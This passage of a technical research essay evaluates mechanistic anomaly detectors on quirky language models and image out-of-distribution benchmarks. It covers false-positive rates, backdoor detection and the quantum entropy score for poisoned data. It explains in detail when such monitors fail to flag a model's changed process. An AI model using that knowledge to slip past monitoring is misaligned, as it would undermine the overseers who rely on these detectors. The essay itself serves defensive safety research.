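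Neither Mallen and colleagues nor Johnston and colleagues report a false-positive rate at a threshold set on trusted data. Mallen and colleagues explain that they followed standard practice by reporting AUROC, which doesn't require choosing an arbitrary threshold, and that the right threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed anomalies. This is a good reason not to recommend one threshold for every use, but they could still have set a threshold that 1% or 5% of held-out easy Alice questions exceeded and counted how many hard Alice questions exceeded it.

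The AUROC between hard groups also doesn't measure how Bob's easy questions score against Alice's hard ones. Neither paper reports that comparison, which was the detector's worst in the two-dimensional example.

### Tests without this control

Many tests of anomaly detectors include no unfamiliar normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers with backdoors, using a held-out set of verified clean pictures as the trusted set. The normal test inputs were clean pictures of the same kind. This is a fair test of whether a detector can find a hidden trigger among ordinary pictures, but any false positives are on familiar inputs.

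The main measure in that test also gives false positives fairly little weight. It is the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which rises as fewer attacks succeed and falls if the system becomes less accurate on clean pictures:

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

with either drop counted as zero if it is negative. Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean picture as an error. Suppose every attack succeeds without the detector and none succeeds with it, but the detector also rejects a tenth of all clean pictures, each of which the classifier had got right. The rating is (1 − 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.95, which sounds excellent for a system that turns away one ordinary picture in ten.

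Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, to compare their detector with other kinds of defense. Someone deploying the detector couldn't choose a threshold this way without knowing which test pictures contained triggers. For practical use, they suggest a threshold that gives a chosen false-positive rate on trusted data, such as 5%, but the backdoor ratings don't show how that threshold would perform.

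Other tests include unfamiliar inputs but count them as anomalies that a detector should catch. Keenan and colleagues, for example, gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers. This is defensible because none of the classifier's ten classes is a house number, so it can't answer correctly. But a detector that flags anything unfamiliar would get credit for doing so in this test. The same tendency would go unnoticed in the backdoor test, and would count against the detector in the quirky-model test if the experimenters set a threshold.

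*MAD Agenda*, an online research agenda for mechanistic anomaly detection, warns that the task differs from detecting off-distribution inputs and lists a large false-positive rate as a concern, but its proposed experiment doesn't include unfamiliar normal inputs. The experiment starts with a distribution on which a model sometimes takes an action, always for the same reason. A researcher finds an explanation for the action, then checks it on inputs from that distribution and on inputs where the model acts for a different reason. Because the normal test inputs again resemble the ones used to find the explanation, an explanation that failed on every new kind of input could pass.

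### A test that fills all four cells

A fuller test would cover all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar input and normal or changed process. The design below is a new proposal, but it needs little beyond the quirky-model data. EleutherAI set aside easy questions for both characters, separate from the trusted set, which can serve as the two groups with familiar inputs, and the hard test set supplies the other two.

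| | Normal process | Changed process |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Easy questions with the first four Alice-like names, held out of the fit. Report the false-positive rate. | Easy questions with Bob-like names. Report the share flagged. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Hard questions with the last twelve Alice-like names. Report the false-positive rate. | Hard questions with the last twelve Bob-like names. Report the share flagged. |

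The experimenter would fit the detector on the trusted set and choose a threshold that 5% of scores in a separate trusted sample exceed. They would apply the same threshold to all four groups. The false-positive rate on familiar normal questions should be near 5%, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the fit or the threshold. Comparing that rate with the rate on unfamiliar normal questions would show how many false alarms novelty adds.

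The easy row needs one more group to avoid repeating the original problem with names, since easy Alice questions would have familiar names and easy Bob questions would have unfamiliar ones. Adding easy questions with the other twelve Alice-like names would show how often a new name alone causes an alarm. Hard questions with the four familiar names would show the effect of difficulty alone. In the repaired benchmark, both changes occur together, so it's unclear which one causes a high score on a hard normal question.

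The groups would also have to be fairly large. If a detector flags none of 1,000 independent normal questions, that shows with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate on such questions is below about 0.3%. A thousand questions are enough to distinguish a 5% rate from a 50% rate, but too few to confirm the very low rates needed for monitoring real traffic.

No published test of changed processes seems to report all four results. Erik Jenner lists the shift between trusted data and normal untrusted data among the factors that could make detection easier or harder, and wants researchers to find out which factors matter most. EleutherAI had the data for all four, but its update reports detection results as AUROCs on the hard test set.

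The closest tests come from related problems. *USAD* (2026) detects batches of adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. It reports a separate false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of ordinary pictures in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Both versions of the detector flagged fewer than 10% of these harmless batches and caught every adversarial one. With the threshold adjusted to flag at most 1% of the harmless batches, they still caught over 99% of the adversarial ones. But that adjustment used the CIFAR-10.1 pictures themselves, which someone with only a trusted set wouldn't have. The detector also judges whole batches, and its anomalies are altered inputs, so the test doesn't measure whether a network has processed a single unfamiliar picture normally.

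*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes a similar separation for models that predict values in tables of data. It reports how often a detector stays silent when the data change harmlessly and how often it raises an alarm when the change is harmful. One statistical test alone stayed silent on only 50% of the harmless changes and caught 80% of the harmful ones. When an alarm also required a second test, based on a drop in the model's confidence, these rates became 83% and 77%. The detector judges whole datasets, and it looks for harmful changes rather than changes in the process the model uses. Still, reporting the two rates separately shows that adding the second test removed about two thirds of the false alarms and caused few additional harmful changes to be missed.

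## What the quirky-model experiments found

The first results on quirky models looked excellent. Mallen and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis distance to probe outputs from Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. Averages for the seven kinds of probe they tried ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, and they saw no significant variation among the eight language models. Detection was nearly perfect on most question sets. The exceptions were SciQ, regional capitals and book authors, where the models hadn't learned to behave very differently for the two characters.

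In the original test, the names showed which prompts were Bob's. When EleutherAI reran the probe method with varied names, the scores were significantly worse, even though a good probe for the answer should ignore the name in the prompt.

Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison on Mistral 7B, an open language model, using raw activations instead of probe outputs. Varying the names lowered the AUROC, in many cases by a lot, or left it unchanged on every question set except modular addition, in which sums wrap around at 113 the way hours wrap around at 12. These later results are therefore better evidence about detecting a changed process than the earlier 0.95.

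### Averages with varied names

With varied names, EleutherAI's first update reports an average AUROC of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, while Johnston and colleagues report 0.816. They report an average of 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. In all three cases the detector was online, meaning it learned only from trusted questions.

The table breaks down the 0.871 and 0.741 scores by question set. Each score combines the detector's results from all layers of the model.

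| Question set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Population (does a city have more than 30,000 inhabitants?) | 1.000 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere (is a city in the northern hemisphere?) | 0.988 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment (is a product review positive?) | 0.687 | 0.541 |
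| SciQ (is an answer to a science question right?) | 0.595 | 0.365 |
| NLI (does one sentence imply or contradict another?) | 0.568 | 0.532 |
| **Average** | **0.871** | **0.741** |

It isn't clear why the two Mistral averages differ, but the most likely reason is that the publications used different versions of the distance. The local outlier factor averages 0.846 in both, so the models and questions probably didn't change. EleutherAI also tried a restricted version that measures distance only along the top principal components. For nine question sets, Johnston and colleagues report Mistral's average over all their online detectors. All nine averages match, to within rounding, when calculated with the restricted version's scores from EleutherAI's tables, but not when calculated with the full distance's scores. However, the restricted scores average 0.83 over the nine sets, not 0.816, so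 this explains most of the gap at best.

The overall averages don't show how much higher the scores are on arithmetic than on everything else. On Llama, the five arithmetic sets average 0.99 and the other five average 0.49, which is no better than guessing. No Llama set scored near the overall average of 0.741. On Mistral, the four arithmetic sets each score 1.000 and the other five average 0.77.

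In the arithmetic experiments, the hard sums contained larger numbers than the trusted ones and names that the detector had never seen, but Bob's questions still scored higher than Alice's in almost every pair. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always hide a changed process. But Alice's hard sums could still all score above a threshold set on easy ones, as in the earlier example of a perfect AUROC with a 100% false-positive rate.

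### SciQ, where the faulty answers looked familiar

In SciQ, the usual answer flips from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues' online detectors, some of which don't use activations directly, had an average AUROC of 0.524 for Mistral and 0.415 for Llama. The Mahalanobis scores in the table, 0.595 for Mistral and 0.365 for Llama, are about as poor.

SciQ's faulty rule may explain how normal questions could score higher than anomalous ones. Bob accepts an answer if it appears in the passage that comes with the question. When he disagrees with Alice on a hard question, he is almost certainly answering "true", which was also the answer to nearly every trusted question.

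EleutherAI's results for Mistral fit this explanation. On questions where the two characters disagree, the AUROC was 0.42 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.30 for the local outlier factor and 0.20 for the restricted distance. On questions where they agree, so that the answer can't favor Bob, all three were between 0.49 and 0.53. (The overall 0.595 can be higher than both of the Mahalanobis figures because it also compares questions from one group with questions from the other.)

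With the restricted distance, a correct answer from Alice looked more suspicious than a faulty one from Bob in about 80% of pairs. This seems to be the cancellation described earlier, in which a faulty rule partly offsets the shift caused by an unfamiliar input.

One could object that SciQ scored badly simply because the faulty rule left too faint a trace. Johnston and colleagues have a measurement that bears on this. At each layer, they took the squared distance between Alice's average activations and Bob's and divided it by the total variance of the two groups together:

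*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ).

No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was an exception to the second pattern. Its activations differed between the characters, but distance from the trusted set didn't rank them correctly. A weak difference in activations can't explain this failure where the separation was large. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the reversal of the labels may have contributed.

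This is probably the clearest case in these experiments of novelty making a detector unreliable. But it involves only one question set, with an accidental and very extreme shift, and the evidence comes mainly from Mistral because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for SciQ.

### Population, where they didn't

The labels reversed just as completely for the city population questions. The experimenters counted the largest cities as easy, so every easy city had more than 30,000 inhabitants and every hard one had fewer. Mallen and colleagues had left this set out of their anomaly detection results because all its easy questions had the same answer.

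Reversing the answers is not enough to defeat a detector, since the detectors did better on this set than on SciQ. Mistral's average score over all the online detectors was 0.909, and EleutherAI got 1.000 with the Mahalanobis distance, even on the questions where Bob and Alice disagree.

EleutherAI's plots of layer 16, a middle layer, suggest why. The shifts from difficulty and from the faulty rule were roughly at right angles, and true and false answers seemed to differ along a separate direction. Difficulty would then add about the same amount to both characters' scores, while the faulty rule would add only to Bob's, even when his answer was familiar.

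Perpendicular shifts alone don't guarantee a high AUROC. The shifts in the earlier two-dimensional example were also perpendicular, but the AUROC on hard questions was only 0.72. It would be about 0.99 if the changed process moved the activations by 7 instead of 3. So Mistral's result on Population makes sense if the faulty rule had a large effect in a direction of its own.

In the same plots, Alice's hard questions lay apart from the trusted ones, so a threshold set on the trusted questions might well produce false positives on most of the hard ones, despite the perfect AUROC.

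Two directions in one layer can also only partly explain the result. In EleutherAI's results, the AUROC for this set averaged only 0.635 across individual layers, so the 1.000 came from combining layers, many of which were much less reliable on their own.

Llama was given the same questions and learned the faulty rule for them, but the detector scored 0.491 on it. A detector's performance therefore depends on how the particular model represents a question's difficulty and the switch to another rule, not just on how new the questions are to a person or how completely the labels change.

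### Low scores with other causes

Some of the low scores in the table have a cause other than novelty. In those cases, the model hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little or nothing to detect.

Johnston and colleagues checked this with the name swap described earlier, which gives each model a "quirkiness" score that is about zero if the model ignores the name. In a second update, EleutherAI used a stricter version that takes the worse of the two characters' results. Llama scored below zero on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, so at least one character wasn't behaving as intended on those sets. We can therefore learn very little about the detector from a detection score near 0.5 on them.

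Removing those three sets still leaves Llama with 0.491 on Population and 0.541 on Sentiment, both of which it did learn. Sentiment is especially useful for comparison because the detectors did badly on both models even though quirkiness was high. The EleutherAI plots that showed no visible shift from easy to hard reviews didn't separate Bob's reviews from Alice's either. The change in process probably changed the activations too little for a distance score to detect, and there was no sign that unfamiliar inputs were hiding it.

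EleutherAI's second update supports this explanation for Llama more generally. The separation *S* between the two characters' activations predicted very well how the Mahalanobis distance performed, and it was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. Collecting more varied trusted questions can't strengthen a weak signal, though it might help a detector that flags only hard questions.

Modular addition on Mistral raises the opposite problem, because the detector's AUROC was 1.000 even though Johnston and colleagues list it among the cases in which the model failed to learn the faulty rule. It was also the only set on which varied names didn't hurt the detector's performance. If the model was answering in the same way for both kinds of name, the detector was only picking out Bob-like names, and every alarm counted as correct was a false positive with respect to the model's process.

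A more generous interpretation is that Mistral may have started a different computation for Bob but couldn't finish it well enough to change its answers, because modular addition is hard for a small language model. The AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities, so a perfect score on a quirky-model test doesn't prove that the detector found a different way of answering.

### Other ways of scoring the same activations

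The other activation-based scores mostly succeed and fail in the same places, as the correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 given earlier suggest.

EleutherAI also tried a normalizing flow, a trained function that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one without losing information. This might have helped if the problem was that activations don't follow a bell curve. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance after the conversion gave almost the same score on each question set as measuring it before. On Llama, the average scores for Mahalanobis distance with and without the flow, the two sparse-autoencoder methods, and the local outlier factor all fell between 0.729 and 0.762. Only the score based on the flow's estimate of each activation's probability was clearly different, and it was worse, at 0.581.

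For SciQ on Llama, these six scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. A vote among them would probably not help much, since they tend to be wrong on the same sets.

### How far to trust the results

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held Llama back as a validation model until it had finished comparing methods. The Llama scores are therefore the fairer test. Trying many combinations of detectors and layers on one model will turn up some that work partly by luck, which may have slightly inflated the best Mistral results.

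EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging" and paused its work on the problem. It accepted that Llama was less quirky than Mistral, mostly because Llama was less confident in its answers, but also because its Bob answers leaned towards the truth. Still, Llama was clearly following two different rules on some of the sets where detection failed. EleutherAI thought this suggested that a model could develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice and that these methods wouldn't reliably detect.

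Johnston and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that detection gets harder as models get more capable. They compared only two models, which is too few to establish a trend, and Mallen and colleagues had found no clear difference among eight. But Mallen and colleagues used fixed names, which might have made the task easy enough to hide a difference.

The experiments have had little follow-up. Johnston and colleagues presented their paper at a 2025 workshop on trust in language models and described the experiments as exploratory. EleutherAI later ran the same test with Tyche, a tool that estimates how far random changes can go before a model's output shifts by a set amount. Treating inputs with small estimates as anomalous did worse than guessing, and comparing the estimates with those for trusted inputs gave a mediocre result. Keenan and colleagues tested their newer method mainly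 on backdoors. No independent group seems to have repeated the activation-based experiments on quirky models, so the evidence still comes from EleutherAI and its collaborators.

### What the scores could mean in false positives

An AUROC of 0.871 sounds fairly good, so it helps to convert it into a false-positive rate. This requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest is that normal and anomalous inputs both have bell-shaped scores with the same standard deviation, and that the anomalous average is *d* standard deviations higher. Then

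AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. To catch 95% of the anomalies, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the anomalous average. The share of normal inputs above that threshold is

false-positive rate = Φ(1.645 − *d*).

For an AUROC of 0.871, *d* is about 1.60, and the false-positive rate is Φ(0.045), or 52%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

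| AUROC | Where it comes from | Implied false-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Average from 2023, with fixed names | 25% |
| 0.871 | Mistral, EleutherAI's first update | 52% |
| 0.816 | Mistral, Johnston and colleagues | 65% |
| 0.741 | Llama, Johnston and colleagues | 77% |

Even at the 2023 average AUROC, a detector would have to flag a quarter of Alice's hard questions to catch nearly all of Bob's. Lowering that false positive rate to 5% takes an AUROC of about 0.99, which the Mahalanobis distance reached on most of the arithmetic sets.

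These rates are only an illustration, since nobody measured them and real distance scores are often lopsided, with a long tail of high values. An average over question sets also doesn't describe any one detector, because each set had its own model and fit. Applying the formula to Llama's ten sets separately gives a rate well under 1% for four of the arithmetic sets, about 18% for modular addition, and between 93% and 98% for the other five. Those rates average about 49%, not 77%. In practice, the detector would either work very well or be nearly useless, and you couldn't tell which from the trusted questions alone.

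The calculation also assumes a threshold that catches 95% of Bob's hard questions. If the threshold were set using Alice's easy questions instead, the detector could flag her hard questions much more or much less often than the table suggests.

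## What image classifiers show about accepting harmless change

The quirky-model results with varied names cover only two language models. Researchers who study image classifiers have tested dozens of detectors on a related problem, out-of-distribution detection, in which a detector must flag pictures that belong to none of the classes the classifier learned. In some of these tests, it must also accept pictures of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Like Alice's hard questions, those pictures test whether a detector accepts harmless unfamiliar inputs. Both lines of research use some of the same detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance.

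### Two kinds of change in a picture

A covariate shift changes how pictures look but not their correct classes. For example, a blurry picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. If *x* is a picture and *y* is its class, a covariate shift changes *p*(*x*), the distribution of pictures, but not *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each class given the picture. A semantic shift adds new values of *y*, which are classes the classifier wasn't trained on. A picture of an airplane is a semantic shift for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

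Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as normal because the classifier should be able to classify them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts them as images to flag because they can make the network's predictions unreliable. Two newer papers, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), also count flagging covariate shifts as correct.

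### When restyled pictures count as normal

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed tests that count harmlessly changed pictures as normal. For one test, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The normal test pictures were more MNIST digits, handwritten digits from another collection, and photographs of house numbers. The pictures to flag included items of clothing.

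When only MNIST digits counted as normal, four established detectors separated digits from clothing with AUROCs above 0.99. Once the other digits also counted as normal, the AUROC fell to 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance and to between 0.37 and 0.40 for the other three detectors. Those three rated a digit as more suspicious than a piece of clothing in over 60% of pairs.

A detector can get near-perfect results on the original test without any information about what the pictures show. Yang, Zhou and Liu built a score from the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, which mostly reflect a picture's style. This score separated MNIST digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.999.

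They then used the style score to correct for style. Their detector, SEM, computes

SEM = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*ₙ),

where *p*(*x*) measures how typical the network's final activations are of the training pictures, and *p*(*x*ₙ) measures the same for the first-layer style statistics. An unfamiliar style should lower both terms, so subtracting one from the other should leave mainly the effect of what the picture shows. SEM scored 0.80 on clothing when all the digits counted as normal, much better than the other detectors. But it scored only 0.95 on the original test, so the correction made the easier task harder.

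SEM assumes that style and content vary independently and that the first layer carries mostly style. A similar correction for quirky models would need activations that reflect a question's difficulty but not the rule the model uses to answer it, and it isn't obvious where to find such activations.

The digits test is severe because more than three quarters of its normal pictures come from outside MNIST. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They supplemented the ordinary photographs with corrupted versions of them, pictures of known classes in other styles, and a newer set of photographs. Most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 0.10 on the harder new-class pictures. The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags a picture when the classifier gives even its top class a low probability.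 Its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

The fall is larger than it looks because about half of the normal pictures in the second test are the same ordinary photographs as in the first. An AUROC over a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. There are 45,000 ordinary photographs and about 50,000 changed pictures, so if all of them count equally, the AUROC for the changed pictures alone is about 0.47. This means MSP gave a changed picture from a known class a higher anomaly score than a picture from a new class slightly more often than not.

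A detector called MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, declined the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. Training the classifier on artificially altered pictures also helped. With one such method, AugMix, the SHE detector improved from 0.612 to 0.697 on the harder new classes, the best result in the ImageNet test.

However, the classifier does not handle every changed picture well. Its accuracy was 76% on the ordinary photographs and 54% on the larger set. Many of the supposed false alarms may therefore have been for pictures that the classifier got wrong, and someone relying on its answers would want to know about those.

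### Holding the style constant

Another weakness of these tests is that pictures of new classes often come from a different source than the training pictures, so they differ in style as well as content. A detector may seem to recognize new classes when it is responding to the difference in style.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) made *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of new-class pictures that avoids most of this problem. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes come from a larger collection of about 21,000, for which the same team gathered pictures in the same way. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took new classes from the larger collection and excluded any that overlapped with the 1,000. For example, they excluded "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also removed every class of living thing, since the labels for those overlap in irregular ways, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could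 tell apart from the known ones by eye. After a final review, they had 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

The study tested nine detectors on 13 image networks. The table gives average AUROCs for four of them. In every column, the pictures to flag come from the new classes, and only the normal pictures change between columns.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Art and other styles | Sketches |
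|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| ViM (combines activations with class scores) | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

All nine detectors scored below 0.5 in the last two columns. With the Mahalanobis distance, a sketch of a known class looked more anomalous than a photograph of a new class in about 69% of pairs. A threshold low enough to flag half of the new-class photographs would probably also flag well over half of the sketches.

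Sketches may differ more from photographs than one kind of photograph differs from another, which could explain why detectors respond more strongly to them. To check this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network to measure how far each picture was from its nearest ImageNet photograph, then compared restyled and new-class pictures at similar distances. Three of the newer detectors, including ViM, still responded more strongly to style. This makes raw dissimilarity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the distances depend on how the separate network measures similarity.

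They also show how small a harmless change can be, using a photograph of an ostrich that ViM ranked as more normal than 99% of the new-class pictures. After they zoomed in on it, the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked the photograph as more normal than only 62% of those pictures.

The most informative experiment used networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so they have no normal process to depart from, and a detector should score near 0.5 on everything. The detectors did so on the new classes, but they reliably scored blurry pictures as anomalous and noisy ones as normal, so those scores must have reflected properties of the pictures. An experimenter could check quirky models in a similar way by running the detector on a language model before its quirky training. If Bob's questions already scored higher than Alice's, the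 detector would be responding to the prompts.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also scored the detectors by counting a picture as normal only if the classifier labeled it correctly. On pictures in art and other styles, this raised MSP's score from 0.480 to 0.761, which suggests that many of its apparent false alarms were on pictures the classifier had misclassified. The Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.378 to 0.584 and was near chance on sketches, at 0.510, so its alarms on restyled pictures were a poor guide to whether the classifier had failed.

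Neither standard measures whether the classifier's process changed. A classifier can mislabel a sketch by relying on the same shapes and textures it always uses.

### Results since 2025

These experiments are a few years old, and most of the networks in them were trained only on ImageNet. Newer detectors often use CLIP, a network trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, which presumably includes many more styles. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, tested nine CLIP-based detectors with and without style changes. The style changes lowered the AUROC of all nine, by between 0.04 and 0.07.

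This is less than most detectors lost in the earlier ImageNet test. Unlike that test, Noda and colleagues' test included restyled pictures of the new classes as well as the known ones, so an unusual style no longer indicated whether a picture's class was known or new. The smaller loss might be due to that difference, to CLIP's broader training, or to both.

Another test used satellite photographs, in which the harmless change was the year the satellite took the picture and the new classes were unfamiliar types of buildings and land use. Every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The classifiers correctly identified at most about 40% of the known classes, so these scores partly reflect weak classifiers.

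*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes covariate-shifted pictures as confounding the model. A version of ASH, a method from 2022, did best in its full-spectrum tests, and the paper's own method did about as well as the other alternatives. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also includes a test that counts changed pictures of known classes as normal, and it calls these pictures challenging. The original finding therefore seems to have held up, although the losses are smaller with some newer networks.

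Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that small improvements will solve the problem. They argue that a distance score measures whether a picture produces unusual activations, not whether it comes from a new distribution. Either can be true without the other. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the activations for the two animals overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.537.

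Li and colleagues also tested whether the distance would work better if it ignored irrelevant directions. They chose the most useful principal components using the same pictures that the detector was supposed to find. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the best components for one set of foreign pictures made the detector worse at finding other sets.

This suggests that real networks have the same problem as the earlier two-dimensional example, where the trusted set wasn't enough to determine which axis to use. It also suggests that examples of one anomaly may not be enough to find the right directions for the next.

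### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Reversing a detector's score, so that low values raise the alarm, usually doesn't fix an AUROC of 0.3, as Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing the Test*. They studied a common kind of test that takes a collection of pictures in ten classes, fits a detector to nine of them without labels, and treats the tenth as the anomaly. They repeated it with each class as the anomaly, using three standard detectors, on the pictures' raw pixels and on compressed versions from another network.

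On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 0.5 for 43% of the combinations of detector and anomalous class with raw pixels, and for 50% with the compressed versions. The percentages were the same on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but only 3% and 23% on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of simple pictures of clothing.

This happens because nine classes of photographs make a very varied normal set. If the tenth class lies in the crowded middle of that set, its pictures are closer to their neighbors than many unusual but normal pictures are to theirs. Ascárate and colleagues measured this overlap as the average share of a picture's nearest neighbors that belong to a different class. It was about 24% for Fashion-MNIST and between 76% and 84% for the other two collections, where the scores were unstable.

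Reversing the score would improve detection of the classes that scored below 0.5 and worsen it for the rest. Someone using the detector doesn't know which kind of anomaly will appear, so they can't know whether to reverse the score. The quirky-model results have the same problem. On Mistral, reversing the Mahalanobis distance would help with the SciQ questions on which the characters disagree, but it would lower the AUROC for addition from 1 to 0.

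An AUROC below 0.5 also doesn't reveal which kind of mistake the detector will make, because it can arise in two ways:

- The normal test inputs may have moved away from the trusted set, like the sketches. A threshold set on trusted data will then produce many false positives.
- The anomalous inputs may lie close to the middle of the trusted set, like the held-out classes. The normal inputs still resemble the trusted ones, so the false-positive rate stays about where the user set it, but the detector misses most of the anomalies.

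Telling these apart requires comparing both groups with held-out trusted inputs. An AUROC just below 0.5 may also be due to chance, especially in a small test.

### A new class is not a changed process

All of these image tests define an anomaly by what is in the picture rather than how the network processes it, and the same image can be anomalous under one definition but normal under the other.

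A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may check a picture of an airplane for its usual features, find a few that happen to match, and confidently answer "dog". A perfect detector of new classes would flag the picture, but if the classifier processed it in the usual way, that flag would be a false positive for mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector would also miss a backdoor that makes the classifier answer "cat" when a small yellow square appears in the corner. It would not flag a photograph of a dog with that square, because the photograph contains no new class, even though the square changes how the classifier reaches its answer.

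A high score on a full-spectrum test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize a changed process. The OpenOOD scores that Keenan and colleagues report for their influence-based detector are also weak evidence of this.

Low scores are more informative. A detector that flags sketches of dogs because their activations are far from those of photographs is making the same mistake that would lead it to flag Alice's hard sums, and changing the task would not prevent it. However, a network might use different features for sketches than for photographs, in which case the alarm would correctly indicate a different process. The image benchmarks have labels for what each picture shows, so researchers can check whether the classifier's answer was correct, but they have no labels for how the network reached it.

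## Correcting the reference with unlabelled or broader data

A detector that has seen only easy questions may flag hard ones simply because it compares them with easy ones. Anyone running a system will soon collect plenty of hard questions, but won't know which answers came from a changed process. Detection that uses such an unlabelled batch is called offline.

The simplest correction is to measure distance from the batch's average instead of the trusted average. In the two-dimensional example, trusted questions center on (0, 0), hard normal ones on (5, 0) and hard anomalous ones on (5, 3). If the batch contains very few anomalies, its average is close to (5, 0), and measuring from there removes the shift caused by difficulty. The same threshold of 5.99 then flags 5% of hard normal questions instead of over 99%, and it still catches 77% of the hard anomalies. The AUROC for separating the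 two groups rises from 0.72 to 0.95.

However, anomalies also pull the average towards themselves. The AUROC is 0.91 if they make up a tenth of the batch and 0.81 if they make up a quarter. If they make up half, it is exactly 0.5, because the average is then equally far from both groups.

### The quantum entropy score

The quantum entropy score uses the batch to decide which directions matter, but still measures distance from the trusted average. It comes from work on poisoned training data. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, looked for pictures that an attacker had added to a training set to give an image classifier a backdoor. Erik Jenner suggested the version for quirky models, which works as follows:

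1. Subtract the trusted mean from each untrusted activation vector and rescale the result by the trusted covariance. This is called whitening. Afterwards, the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Compute the covariance of the whitened untrusted batch and find its principal components. A component with a variance *v*ᵢ above 1 is a direction of excess variance, in which the batch varies more than the trusted set does.
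3. Give each component the weight *w*ᵢ = exp(α(*v*ᵢ − 1)/(*v*_max − 1)), where *v*_max is the largest variance.
4. Score each input by Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is its whitened distance from the trusted mean along component *i*.

If α is 0, all the weights are equal and the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. If α is very large, only the top component counts. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, which gives the top component about 55 times the weight of a component with no excess variance.

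Using only the top component can fail, and so can weighting all components equally. With 500 poisoned pictures that all shared one trigger, using only the top component left 118 of them in the data, while the intermediate setting α = 4 left none. With about 62 poisoned pictures divided among three triggers, equal weights left 22 and α = 4 left 5.

Whitening also affected how many poisoned pictures the method found. In a test with 5,000 clean pictures and 125 poisoned ones, it found none of the poisoned pictures without whitening, 51 when it whitened by the covariance of the whole contaminated set, and 124 when it used an estimate of the clean pictures' covariance. A trusted set makes the clean covariance much easier to estimate.

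In the two-dimensional example, suppose half the hard questions are anomalous. All the hard questions share the difficulty shift, so the variance within the batch stays at 1 on the first axis. The process shift affects only the anomalous half and raises the variance on the second axis to 3.25. With α = 4, the second axis gets 98% of the weight, and the AUROC rises from 0.72 to 0.97. A threshold that 5% of trusted questions exceed would flag about 7% of hard normal questions and 88% of hard anomalous ones.

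This works only if step 2 measures variance around the batch's own average. If it measured variance around the trusted average, the difficulty shift would count as variance, and the first axis would get most of the weight. The original formula measures variance around an estimate of the clean average, but Johnston and colleagues describe using the covariance of the test data, which is normally computed around that data's own average.

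The score also reduces the effect of a shared shift without removing it. If only one of 500 components had excess variance, the other 499 would together have about nine times its weight. Many small harmless shifts could still add up.

### When the batch points the wrong way

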